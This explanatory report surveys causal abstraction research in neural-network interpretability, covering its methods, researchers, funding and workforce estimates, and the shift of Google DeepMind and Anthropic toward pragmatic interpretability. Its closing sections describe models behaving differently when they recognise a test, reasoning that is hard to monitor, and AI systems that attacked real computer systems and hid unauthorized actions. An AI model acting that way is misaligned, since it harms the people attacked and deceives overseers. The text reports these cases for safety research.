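Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests an explanation by swapping activations, but it makes only swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged if the explanation is correct. If a part of the network is supposed to store S, the researcher replaces its activations with those from another input with the same S. Parts that are irrelevant according to the explanation get activations from random inputs. If the network then performs much worse, the explanation is incomplete.

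Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions can each accept an explanation that the other rejects. Suppose a network stores x in two places, a and b, and outputs a + b, and the proposed explanation is that it doubles the larger of the two. Scrubbing accepts this explanation because it only swaps a between inputs with the same x, so a and b always agree. An interchange intervention can make them differ. If x is 1 in the base input and 5 in the source input, replacing a with its source value makes the network output 5 + 1 = 6, but the explanation predicts 10.

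The reverse happens when an explanation is incomplete. If a researcher correctly says where an adding network stores x + y, but doesn't say which part carries z, interchange interventions on x + y will all succeed because they leave that part alone. Scrubbing replaces the values in that part with values from random inputs, and the network gives wrong answers. Scrubbing is therefore better at exposing omissions, while interchange interventions are better at exposing mistakes about how the parts combine. Neither test would rule out a completely free alignment map, since we could extend the lookup table to cover both kinds of swap.

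In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks work in the same way, without proposing an algorithm. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score is near 1 if the two networks can't be told apart this way, and near 0 if they always can.

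They tested this on 600 small networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks used six known methods, four based on sorting and two on counting. Scores were high between networks that used the same method, averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods, and fell to 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task of choosing the right name, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies had found that the two families solve this task differently.

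Sun and Toneva cite the 2025 theorem as the extreme case in their theory. If all alignment maps are allowed, every network counts as implementing every explanation, so equivalence is uninformative. They avoid this partly by measuring similarity with linear maps. Their method therefore still assumes something about how networks store information, but it can at least show that two networks differ before anyone has a good hypothesis about either.

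### Who made the decisive moves

Where a degree is not on record, the table describes the person's field by their research.

| Person | Field | Employer or university |
|---|---|---|
| Denis Sutter | Machine learning | ETH Zurich |
| Julian Minder | Machine learning | EPFL |
| Thomas Hofmann and Tiago Pimentel | Computer science | ETH Zurich |
| Atticus Geiger | Linguistics, with a dissertation on causal abstraction | His own research group, then Goodfire |
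| Jacqueline Harding | Philosophy | – |
| Thomas Icard | Philosophy | Stanford |
| Qing Yao, Sasha Boguraev and Kyle Mahowald | Language models and syntax | University of Texas at Austin |
| Antonio Di Maio | – | ETH Zurich |
| Alan Sun | Machine learning | Carnegie Mellon |
| Mariya Toneva | Machine learning | Max Planck Institute for Software Systems |

Harding has published in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* on what it takes for a language model to represent something. That is good evidence of a philosophical background, but the count uses only degrees and dissertations to classify formal training, so Harding remains unclassified.

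Machine-learning researchers proved the theorem. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Sutter derived the basic proof from an idea of Pimentel's, and Pimentel then refined it. The proof relies mainly on the difference between countable and uncountable sets, which is standard material in an undergraduate mathematics degree. Philosophers had identified the underlying problem decades earlier, but finding the new version didn't require knowing their work.

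Geiger, Harding and Icard distinguished whether a network implements an algorithm from whether saying so explains anything, two questions that the theorem doesn't separate. They also showed that a standard account of representation doesn't solve the problem. Philosophical training clearly helped with both. But Sutter and colleagues had already suggested that generalization should play a crucial role, and had run the experiment with new names. The tests that exposed the false carry variable also came from machine learning, while the gender example drew on linguistics. The definitions everyone used came from causal inference, through Beckers and Halpern, but no specialist in that field wrote any of these four papers.

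The two sides were also on good terms. Sutter and colleagues thanked Geiger and Potts for comments in 2025, and Geiger again in 2026.

Little of the money was meant for causal abstraction research. In 2025, Minder had support from MATS, a programme that trains researchers in AI safety. Sutter, the lead author of the best-known objection to causal abstraction, did the work without a paid post in the field and thanked his parents for supporting him financially through his graduate studies. By 2026, Sutter and Di Maio had funding from the Swiss National Science Foundation, but for a project on mobile networks. Mahowald acknowledged funding from the US National Science Foundation and Coefficient Giving, which also funded Geiger's group.

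## Causal-inference and category-theory groups that extend the theory

Much of the recent work on causal abstraction comes from people outside both the Stanford group and AI safety, including theorists at a quantum computing company, a biostatistician, and computer scientists in Montréal and Grenoble. Some want to explain neural networks in particular, while others want to summarize complicated systems in general, including neural networks.

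### Interventions that change a rule

The two communities worked together on *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2023), which Riccardo Massidda and Davide Bacciu of the University of Pisa wrote with Atticus Geiger and Thomas Icard. Beckers and Halpern's definitions covered only hard interventions. The paper extends them to soft interventions, which give a variable a new rule for determining its value.

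In the tiny adding network used earlier, S stands for a + b, w stands for c, and the output is o = a + b + c. If we change the output rule to o = 2a + 2b + c, this translates into a new rule for the algorithm, O = 2S + w. If we change it to o = a + c, there is no translation, because S = 9 could mean that a is 4 or that a is 9, and these give different outputs.

The map τ from low-level to high-level states determines how each hard intervention translates, but for a soft intervention, comparing the resulting states can leave several candidates for the high-level rule. The four authors therefore added a stricter definition that allows only one translation. They also proved that this translation must take a specific form when each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables.

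Geiger and Icard could use this result in their theory of neural networks, and their 2025 paper also covers soft interventions. Massidda's interest was broader. In a talk abstract for the Amsterdam Causality Meeting, he presents abstraction as a way to substitute smaller causal models for ones with too many variables to handle. Both aims needed the same mathematics, which probably made it easier for the three to work together.

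### One equation for many definitions

By 2026 causal abstraction had at least half a dozen definitions. Robin Lorenz and Sean Tull, of the quantum computing company Quantinuum in London, brought many of them together in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*. They used category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes combine.

They start from the queries that people put to a model, such as "what is the output if someone sets S?" A high-level query Q_H and a low-level query Q_L match if

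$$\tau_{\text{out}} \circ Q_L = Q_H \circ \tau_{\text{in}}$$

As with exact and uniform transformations, running the detailed model and then translating its output gives the same result as translating first and then running the simple model. Category theorists call a family of maps that satisfies equations like this a natural transformation.

Researchers usually start with a specific low-level intervention, such as a = 4 and b = 5, and look for its high-level translation. Lorenz and Tull argue that starting with the high-level intervention and leaving the values unspecified is simpler, so that "set S to something" corresponds to "set a and b to something". They found that most existing definitions, including the one based on interchange interventions, fit this top-down pattern. The main exceptions are exact transformations in their general form and the distributed abstractions behind DAS.

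Their approach also led them to a stronger notion, *mechanism-level* abstraction. Constructive abstraction compares what two models do under intervention. Mechanism-level abstraction also requires each rule of the simple model to match a particular piece of the detailed one. In the adding network, O = S + w matches the piece that computes o from a, b and c. Lorenz and Tull proved that a constructive abstraction has this property exactly when its grouping of variables meets a condition on the arrows between them, so we can check for it by looking at the arrows. Markus Englberger and Devendra Singh Dhami had independently arrived at essentially the same notion in 2025.

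This is closer to what people usually mean when they say one part of a network carries out one step of an algorithm. The main examples in Beckers and Halpern's 2018 paper pass the stricter test, but nobody knows how many explanations of trained networks would pass it.

Lorenz and Tull give three motivations: explaining neural networks, answering causal questions when the data are at the wrong level of detail, and building AI systems that learn causal variables from raw data. They extend the theory to quantum circuits, where interchange interventions are difficult because an unknown quantum state can't be copied. They define a version that avoids copying, but it applies only to sets of variables that don't affect one another.

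Lorenz and Tull imagine a quantum circuit that predicts where a photograph was taken. They propose that it identifies the weather and the type of road, uses these to infer the country, and then picks a location. They give the equations such a circuit would have to satisfy, but they don't test a real one. They also worry that forcing a circuit to fit an ordinary causal model could remove the quantum effects that make it useful.

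### Finding an algorithm without a guess

Lorenz and Tull's equation, like DAS, needs a candidate algorithm. People can propose one for addition but would struggle to propose one for a network that predicts how proteins fold. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the high-level model from the network instead.

They assume that the low-level variables affect each other only through a small number of hidden factors. For example, suppose neurons 1 and 2 feed a factor F, which affects neurons 4 and 5. Neurons 2 and 3 feed another factor, G, which affects neurons 5 and 6. An observer who sees only the neurons would find these effects:

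| | Affects 4 | Affects 5 | Affects 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neuron 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neuron 3 | No | Yes | Yes |

The second row is the other two combined, so two factors are enough to explain the table. We can identify them because neuron 1 feeds only F and neuron 3 feeds only G. Saulus and colleagues call such neurons *anchors*. They proved that if every factor has an anchor among the neurons that feed it and another among the neurons it affects, there is only one way to divide the table into that number of factors. Neuron 2 can still feed both factors, which constructive abstraction would not allow.

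They also proved that the model made up of the factors is a uniform transformation of the original system, in Beckers and Halpern's sense. Fixing a single neuron usually changes only part of a factor's rule, so they translate that intervention into an interventional, a type of intervention Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2025. The factors' values are harder to determine than the connections. If each factor is a weighted sum of neurons, we can recover its values up to a change of scale and starting point, as with a temperature in unknown units.

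In simulations where the theory predicts this kind of recovery, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. Randomly rotating the true factors also gave fairly high correlations, from 0.64 to 0.70 in the six settings reported in detail. The learned factors scored between 0.73 and 0.93 in those settings, so the improvement over random rotation ranged from slight to large.

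Saulus and colleagues then trained five small networks, each with 96 hidden neurons, to tell whether a number up to a million is divisible by 6. A person would check whether it is even and whether its digits add up to a multiple of 3. The researchers learned up to three factors from each network and compared them with these concepts:

| Concept | Best linear correlation | Best score on a measure that allows curved relationships |
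|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (irrelevant to the task) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The method clearly found evenness. The linear result for divisibility by 6 adds almost nothing, because every multiple of 6 is even. The two properties have a correlation of 0.45 among whole numbers, so a factor with a correlation of 0.80 with evenness should also have a correlation of about 0.36 with divisibility by 6. The score of 0.55 on the other measure is a little more than evenness alone could produce.

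The sum of the digits did barely better than the irrelevant concept. The method may have missed it, or the networks may test for multiples of 3 another way. Discovering algorithms is generally difficult in this respect, because a surprising answer could be either a mistake or the most interesting result. The researchers also have to choose the number of factors, and their theorems assume this choice is correct.

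All three authors work at Mila, an AI institute in Québec, and at the Université de Montréal. Canada's research council NSERC and the CIFAR AI chairs programme supported them. They name interpretability and steering as their motivation, but they expect the assumption of a few hidden factors to suit genes and brains too.

### How far to trust a score

Interpretability researchers often run a few thousand swaps and report one percentage. They may also check the results as they come in and stop when the percentage seems stable. Medical statisticians have long known that this can mislead, because someone who checks often enough will eventually see a good result by chance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies the statisticians' remedies to neural networks.

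The first step is to state which inputs and which interventions a score is supposed to cover, so that it becomes an estimate of a definite average. If we fix the number of tests n in advance, we can be at least 1 − δ confident that the estimate is within ε of the true average when

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For 95% confidence, a margin of five percentage points takes 738 swaps, and a margin of one point takes about 18,400. The 95% confidence no longer holds if we check the result as we go and stop when we like it.

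Asiaee therefore uses intervals that remain valid whenever we stop. One way to construct them is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the true score is m. After n tests, the gambler has

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_t(B_t-m)\big)$$

Here B_t is the result of test t, for example 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, and λ_t is a stake chosen before seeing B_t. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. We can therefore rule out every value of m against which the gambler has reached $20. The remaining values form a 95% interval, however often we looked at the results.

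Asiaee tested this on a network that recognises handwritten digits and has 512 neurons in its second hidden layer. One simplified version kept only the 256 neurons whose activity varied most. When each of these had a 10% chance of taking its value from another image, the simplified version agreed with the original 99.0% of the time. The betting method needed 64 tests to establish that the true agreement rate was at least 90%, while a simpler method that also allows early stopping needed 1,141.

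When the chance of swapping each neuron rose to 50%, agreement fell to 68.9%, and none of the 12 simplified networks could be shown to reach 90%. We can therefore conclude little from an accuracy of 99% unless we know how the researcher chose the swaps.

The method also lets researchers concentrate tests on suspected weak spots, using weights to correct for the uneven sampling. This can reveal failures sooner, but it raised the number of tests needed to certify the good network from 64 to 131.

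Asiaee tested GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John. Restoring the normal activity of between 3 and 13 attention heads, components that move information between words, recovered 96% to 97% of the model's usual preference for the right name. Certifying at least 95% recovery took 357 tests for the 13-head version and 840 for the 3-head version.

These guarantees cover only sampling uncertainty. As Asiaee acknowledges, they don't show that the metric captures the right causal structure. For example, the flexible alignment maps that matched untrained Pythia models to an algorithm could receive an excellent certificate.

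Asiaee works in the biostatistics department at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Two American funders of health research, the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute and the National Institute of Mental Health, partly supported the work, but its main subject is neural networks.

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) ask whether the usual metrics measure the right thing. They assembled ten systems for which experts agree on a good high-level explanation, including a gas of simulated particles, predators and prey, heat flow, and the MOS 6502 microprocessor. Only one is a neural network, a transformer whose weights a compiler generated from a known program. For each system, they also made incorrect explanations and checked which of more than 30 metrics distinguished these from the accepted ones.

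Causal metrics did best overall, but interchange intervention accuracy detected only two of six subtle faults in a set of controlled tests. Its weaknesses include checking only the final output and, as the comparison with causal scrubbing showed, not intervening on parts of the system that the explanation omits.

Méloux and colleagues propose a *causal abstraction error* that can check intermediate variables and also scrambles these leftover parts:

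$$\text{CAE} = \text{average of } D\big(\text{explanation under } \nu,\;\; \tau(\text{system under } \mu)\big)$$

Here ν and μ are matching high-level and low-level interventions, and D measures how far apart their results are. This resembles the averaged version of approximate abstraction that Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern described in 2019. It detected all six faults, while a version that didn't scramble the leftovers missed two.

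The researchers designed the six faults to be hard to detect without intervening, so the failure of metrics based on observation is unsurprising. The comparison with interchange intervention accuracy is more informative, although the same people designed both the tests and the metric that performed best.

In most of the systems, 30 random interventions were enough to expose a wrong explanation, but rare errors take more. If an explanation fails on 1% of interventions, it takes about 300 random ones to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. In the compiled transformers, the number needed depended on how rare the error was, not on the size of the network.

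The new metric can't rule out contrived alignment maps either. Tiago Pimentel of ETH Zürich, who also worked on the proof that flexible maps can match any algorithm, wrote the paper with three researchers at a computer science laboratory in Grenoble. The French national research centre CNRS and MIAI, a Grenoble AI institute, partly supported the work.

### Where these researchers meet

The main meeting in 2025 was a one-day workshop, Causal Abstractions and Representations, at the Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence conference in Rio de Janeiro on July 25. AUAI's *Workshops* (2025) lists five organisers: Yorgos Felekis (Warwick), Riccardo Massidda (Pisa), Urmi Ninad (TU Berlin), Adèle Ribeiro (Münster) and Fabio Massimo Zennaro (Bergen). Sander Beckers gave a keynote, apparently online.

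The workshop's *call for papers* (2025) invited work on causal abstraction, on learning causal variables from raw data, and on causal graphs whose nodes are groups of variables. It also invited benchmarks and critical views on whether abstraction is usable in practice. The list of topics did not include interpretability or AI safety, although the call welcomed real-world applications in general. The workshop had no formal proceedings, so there is no published volume to count its papers from. The conference hosted a separate workshop on safe AI the same day.

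Some of these people had already contributed to the 2022 conference. The *Accepted Papers* (2022) of the UAI Workshop on Causal Representation Learning include a talk by Zennaro reviewing the competing definitions of abstraction and a paper co-written by Simon Lacoste-Julien. Beckers was an invited speaker there too, according to his list of *Talks*.

An online seminar, CARE, met on Thursdays between conferences. Valence Labs' *Causality, Abstraction, Reasoning, & Extrapolation* lists the organisers as Jason Hartford, Chandler Squires and Dhanya Sridhar, a co-author of the Montréal paper. Unlike the workshop, the seminar explicitly included mechanistic interpretability. Beckers spoke there in 2024 about generalizing causal abstraction. Hartford, listed in CHAI's *Seminar series* as being at the University of Manchester, has also given a talk to the healthcare project that now employs Beckers.

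### What keeps them apart from AI safety

All four 2026 papers build on the Stanford group's work. None of the ten authors lists an AI safety organisation as an employer.

| Work | Employers and named funders | Role of neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* | Quantinuum | One motivation among several |
| Saulus and colleagues | Mila and Université de Montréal; NSERC and CIFAR | Main motivation, alongside biology |
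| Asiaee | Vanderbilt; two health research funders | Main subject |
| Méloux and colleagues | Grenoble and ETH Zürich; CNRS and MIAI | One system out of ten |

Location explains little about these groups. Massidda and Bacciu worked from Pisa with researchers at Stanford, and anyone could join an online seminar. Lorenz and Tull work in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters.

A lack of programming skill doesn't explain much either, since three of the four papers include experiments on neural networks. But the largest of these networks was GPT-2 small, with about 124 million parameters, while the Stanford group had already moved on to a model with 7 billion in 2023. Running experiments on large models takes engineering experience and computing power, and it is hard to tell whether the researchers lacked the experience, lacked the computing power, or didn't need larger models for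 their questions.

Differences in subject probably matter more. Someone who wants to simplify a climate model or explain a quantum circuit has no particular reason to join a language-model laboratory, even if the mathematics is the same. Funding may reinforce these differences. The public and health research bodies in the table support many kinds of science, whereas Geiger's grants were for interpretability. Still, Asiaee wrote about interpretability with support from health funders, so funding doesn't always determine a researcher's subject.

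Researchers also have some contact through events. Lacoste-Julien spoke about learning causal variables at ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *CIFAR Workshop* (2024), which had causality, neuroscience and AI safety in its title. But this is a much weaker connection than the one between the Pisa and Stanford researchers, who wrote a paper together.

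## How many people work on causal abstraction, and what laboratories hire for

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* puts the work on causal abstraction at 10 to 30 full-time equivalents (FTE), the most direct published figure. The review is an annual survey that sorts AI safety papers and blog posts into research agendas. No one keeps a register of people who work on causal abstraction, and most of them also work on something else.

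The entry names seven people: Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard, Theodora-Mara Pîslar, Sara Magliacane, Jiuding Sun and Jing Huang. Pîslar and Magliacane were at the University of Amsterdam when Pîslar and colleagues published their work on combining algorithms. Even if all seven worked on nothing else, they would amount to only 7 FTE, and Potts and Icard are professors who work on many other subjects. The estimate therefore assumes that people the entry doesn't name do much of the work.

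Arb Research acknowledges that its figures are rough. The reviewers say they aren't specialists in most of the areas, spent about two hours on each entry, and used only public information. The entry on causal abstraction shows some signs of this. It lists academic groups, Google DeepMind and Goodfire as funders, but not Coefficient Giving, which funded both Geiger's research group and the review. Its two critiques are about interpretability in general and don't include the 2025 proof about unrestricted alignment maps, which is a much more specific objection.

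The review's figures for other interpretability work give a sense of scale:

| Line of work | What researchers do | Estimated FTE | Works listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Work out a model's internal algorithms part by part | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding | Split activations into many candidate features | 50–100 | 44 |
| Monitoring concepts | Find directions for concepts such as refusal, and watch them | 50–100 | 11 |
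| Activation engineering | Edit activations to change behaviour | 20–100 | 15 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Apply simple tools to specific safety problems | 30–60 | 3 |
| Lie and deception detectors | Detect when a model says something it represents as false | 10–50 | 11 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | Read out what a model knows but doesn't say | 20–40 | 9 |
| Causal abstraction | Test whether a model implements a given algorithm | 10–30 | 3 |
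| Model diffing | Compare a model before and after further training | 10–30 | 9 |

We can't add these rows up, because Arb Research lists some of the same people and papers under several headings. The entries for pragmatic interpretability and "other interpretability" list the same ten people and the same range of 30 to 60 FTE. The ten include David Chalmers, the philosopher who answered Putnam's argument about rocks and programs, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and presumably has little time to run experiments. The website version of the first entry, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability*, repeats the names and the range. Adding up all 14 interpretability entries would give 384 to 934 FTE, which is certainly too many.

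The number of listed works gives a rough check on the figure of 30 FTE for causal abstraction. If its researchers produced listed works at the same rate as those in sparse coding, its three works would take 3 to 7 FTE. At the slower rate of reverse engineering, they would take 9 to 18 FTE. Both ranges suggest that 30 is too high.

But the check depends heavily on where the reviewers filed each paper. Their reverse engineering category includes the benchmark that compared DAS with its rivals, the paper on how models track characters' beliefs, and *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, which Geiger wrote with Yiwei Wu and Raphaël Millière. Two more of his papers are under in-context learning and sparse coding. Adding these five brings causal abstraction to eight works, and the same calculation then gives 9 to 18 FTE at the faster rate and 24 to 48 at the slower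 one. So where the subject's boundary is drawn matters about as much as the headcount. The range of 10 to 30 is a reasonable summary of that uncertainty, not a measurement.

### Compared with the whole safety workforce

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a separate estimate, counts by organisation instead of by agenda. It puts technical AI safety research at 604 FTE and policy, governance and other non-technical work at about 500. Causal abstraction would then make up 1.7% to 5% of the technical total.

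The analyst looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what the post calls "an intuitive guess". The ten organisations listed under interpretability have an estimated total of 122 FTE. The largest are Anthropic with 40, Goodfire with 29, Transluce with 15 and David Bau's group at Northeastern with 12.

The total is probably too low. One reader wrote that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the table. Another was surprised at how few researchers were listed for Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The analyst agreed that including people who work on safety only part of the time could raise the total a lot.

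The new version's figures for past years are much higher than an earlier version's, but much of the increase could come from assuming that every organisation has had its present size since it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010. The increase is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for another reader's inference that the current figure might also be 50% to 100% too low. If the true total were that much higher, causal abstraction's share would be between 0.8% and 3.3%.

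These percentages compare two different kinds of count, because the list of organisations leaves out many of the people who work on causal abstraction. It has no entry for Geiger's research group, Potts's or Icard's students, or any of the groups in Pisa, Grenoble and Montréal that have extended the theory. Small university groups are easy to miss if they have no interest in being listed as AI safety organisations.

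Both estimates also date from 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical safety work grows by 21% a year. We have no direct evidence that causal abstraction grew as fast, but if it did, 10 to 30 FTE would have become 12 to 36 by late 2026.

### A count of authors

Author lists are a better guide to who does the work than to how much time they spend on it. A count made for this text covers seven papers from 2026: *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, *Parasite Features*, *Bucketing the Good Apples*, and the papers by Saulus and colleagues, Asiaee, Méloux and colleagues, and Sun and Toneva. They have at least 21 different authors:

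| Employer or university | Authors | Field of research |
|---|---|---|
| ETH Zurich | 3 | Machine learning and computer science; one unclassified |
| Mila and Université de Montréal | 3 | Machine learning |
| A computer science laboratory in Grenoble | 3 | Computer science |
| University of Texas at Austin | 3 | Language models and syntax |
| Quantinuum | 2 | Category theory and quantum computing |
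| Stanford | 2 | Philosophy; symbolic systems |
| Carnegie Mellon | 1 | Machine learning |
| Max Planck Institute for Software Systems | 1 | Machine learning |
| Vanderbilt University Medical Center | 1 | Biostatistics |
| Goodfire | 1 | Linguistics, with a dissertation on causal abstraction |
| Unclassified | 1 | – |

At least 17 of the 21 people in the sample work or study at universities or research institutes. Geiger, at Goodfire, is the only one known to work for an AI company whose business is interpretability, and nobody lists Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind as an affiliation. But the sample comes from papers about theory and testing, chosen because they bear on the questions in this report. A sample of papers that merely use DAS would probably include more people from companies, and laboratories also do work they never publish.

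The seven papers have 21 authors from ten institutions or groups of institutions, and no author appears on more than one paper. If a few full-time specialists produced most of the research, we would expect to see the same names more often. Geiger is an exception, since a wider search shows that he co-wrote at least two other papers that appeared in 2026.

We can use the overlap between two lists to guess at the number of people on neither. Biologists do this with fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. Here the first catch is the seven people named by Arb Research, and the second is the 21 authors. Two people, Geiger and Icard, are in both. If each list were a random draw from the same N people, then

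$$N \approx \frac{7 \times 21}{2} \approx 74$$

A standard correction for small samples lowers this to 58.

The lists are not random draws. Geiger and Icard are prominent, so they were more likely than most to be on both, which makes the estimate too low. People also enter and leave the field between one year and the next, and this makes it too high. The estimate is also sensitive to the size of the overlap, which is only two people. The first formula would give 49 with three people in common and 147 with one. The calculation still shows that the named people are probably a minority of those involved.

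These 58 to 74 people publish on the subject but don't spend all their time on it. If they spend between a fifth and two fifths of their working time on it, they amount to about 12 to 30 full-time equivalents. That is close to Arb Research's range, but it is only weak support because the fractions are guesses.

### Icard's students

Another way to gauge supply is to count how many people with the right training took up the subject. Icard, who supervised much of the formal work at Stanford, has published an undated, partial list of his recent and current students, which includes eight doctoral students and seven from the master's programme in symbolic systems.

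At least five of these 15 have published on neural networks. Geiger, Duligur Ibeling and Jacqueline Harding are doctoral students. The other two took the master's programme. Junyi Tao worked with Jing Huang on predicting when a language model will make mistakes, and Li Puyin is the first author of *Bucketing the Good Apples*. Of the five, only Geiger is known to work at an AI company. Harding was still a student when Icard published the list.

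Six of the eight doctoral students are or were in philosophy, some jointly with law or symbolic systems, and Harding is the only one of the six known to have written about neural networks. The other two, Ibeling and Geiger, took doctorates in computer science and linguistics, and both worked on the theory of causal abstraction. So even among philosophy students whose adviser helped create the field, few seem to work on it.

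Most of these students probably had other interests. Icard's research also covers how people with limited time and memory should reason, the logic of probability, and the psychology of causal judgement. Only one of the eight works he lists as representative is about causal abstraction, and a philosophy student might well choose him as an adviser for one of the other seven. The list of students is not evidence that laboratories turned them away, or that they couldn't have done the work.

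The list also helps in deciding whether to count Harding, whose doctorate in philosophy and symbolic systems will meet the rule for formal training once it's finished. It seems reasonable to count a student who has already published on the subject.

### How many formally trained people have paid posts?

We can estimate the number of formally trained people in paid posts from the size of the whole workforce and the share of the work they do. The best available guide to that share is the 2025 theory paper by Geiger and colleagues, which has eleven authors, four of them formally trained under the full rule.

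That share is probably too high for the paid posts, because two of the four, Icard and Noah Goodman, are professors. Without the three professors on the paper, eight authors remain, and two of them qualify (Geiger and Ibeling). So we can use 2 in 8 as the low share and 4 in 11 as the high one. Applied to the two ends of Arb Research's range, these give

$$10 \times \tfrac{2}{8} = 2.5 \text{ FTE} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 30 \times \tfrac{4}{11} \approx 10.9 \text{ FTE}$$

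If each person spends half of their time on causal abstraction, that is between 5 and 22 people. Stricter rules give lower numbers:

| Who counts as formally trained | Low and high share | FTE | People, at half time each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a degree in one of the four subjects | 0 of 8; 2 of 11 | 0–5.5 | 0–11 |
| Also computer scientists with a dissertation in logic | 1 of 8; 3 of 11 | 1.3–8.2 | 3–16 |
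| Anyone with a degree or dissertation in the four subjects | 2 of 8; 4 of 11 | 2.5–10.9 | 5–22 |

The zero in the top row is too low, since it should include Harding, assuming that the doctorate is funded. But it does reflect the fact that none of the theory paper's junior authors is known to have a graduate degree with "philosophy", "logic" or "mathematics" in its title.

Arb Research surveys AI safety, so its range probably misses people who develop causal abstraction for other reasons, such as Robin Lorenz, Sean Tull, Riccardo Massidda, Fabio Massimo Zennaro, Yorgos Felekis, Markus Englberger and Devendra Singh Dhami. It isn't clear how many of these seven have qualifying degrees or spend much of their time on the subject. If all seven do, the upper figure under the full rule rises from 22 to 29.

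So the low estimate is about 5 people and the high estimate about 30. The best guess might be a dozen, roughly the geometric mean of the two, though the true number could plausibly be half or twice that.

The largest source of error is the starting range, whose upper end is three times its lower end. The second largest is the assumption about working time. The same FTE would mean half as many people if everyone with a paid post worked on causal abstraction full time, and twice as many if they gave it a quarter of their time. The shares are also uncertain because they come from one paper with eleven authors, and a long theoretical paper is likely to attract logicians. The share of logicians is probably lower in a team that mostly runs experiments.

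None of these errors is large enough for the true count to be several hundred people instead of a dozen. Someone with a doctorate in logic who hopes to be paid mainly for work on causal abstraction faces a very small job market, in which one new grant or departure makes a noticeable difference.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

The outlook is different for people willing to work on interpretability more broadly, because a few large employers dominate that market. Two of them, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have moved away from the goal of fully explaining how a network works.

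The change at Google DeepMind came first. On December 1, 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had given up "ambitious reverse-engineering" over the previous year in favour of what they call pragmatic interpretability. They now pick problems they think stand between current AI and a safe outcome, prefer those where their skills give them an advantage, and use experiments to check their progress. Neel Nanda was also one of the three researchers who argued in 2023 that DAS, a causal abstraction method, can find misleading directions.

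In practice, checking progress requires a *proxy task*, a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for a more serious problem later. Nanda's talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, starts with an example from Anthropic. A safety test is less informative if the model can tell it's being tested, since it may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's interpretability team studied this "evaluation awareness" in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

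Researchers can approach such a problem by looking for a direction in the activations that corresponds to recognising a test, suppressing that direction, and seeing whether the model's behaviour gets worse. They need only one concept, one place to intervene and a measurable result, rather than a complete algorithm for how the model decides what to do.

This kind of work still relies on interventions but drops the high-level model. A pragmatic researcher may only want to know what happens when we turn one direction up or down.

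The pragmatic approach also makes more use of probes, which causal abstraction was partly meant to replace. A probe that reliably detects deception would be useful even if the model never used the information the probe reads. But if the link between the activations and the behaviour was only a correlation in the test data, it may disappear in a new setting or after more training, and the probe may fail without anybody noticing.

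Joshi, Mueller and colleagues make a broader version of this case in a position paper from early 2026. They say interpretability researchers keep reporting findings that don't generalise and drawing causal conclusions that go beyond their evidence. In their view, causal inference specifies what makes a mapping from activations to high-level structure valid, and what data or assumptions are needed to establish one. Aaron Mueller led the benchmark on which DAS did well, and Dhanya Sridhar, another of the six authors, works in Montréal on discovering abstractions.

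If Mueller and Sridhar are right, teams that build monitors need causal inference as much as teams that reverse-engineer networks do. But the two researchers already work in this area, so it's no surprise that they find it important. A stronger argument would be an example of a monitor that failed in use because of a flaw that a causal test would have caught beforehand.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

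Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that the team had historically tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable.

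Lindsey gives two reasons for the urgency. The first is that reading a model's written reasoning may stop being enough to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. So Anthropic wants monitors that inspect activations directly. It already runs some in production, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a main defence.

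The other reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators then want to know what the model was "thinking", or which parts of its situation led it to act as it did.

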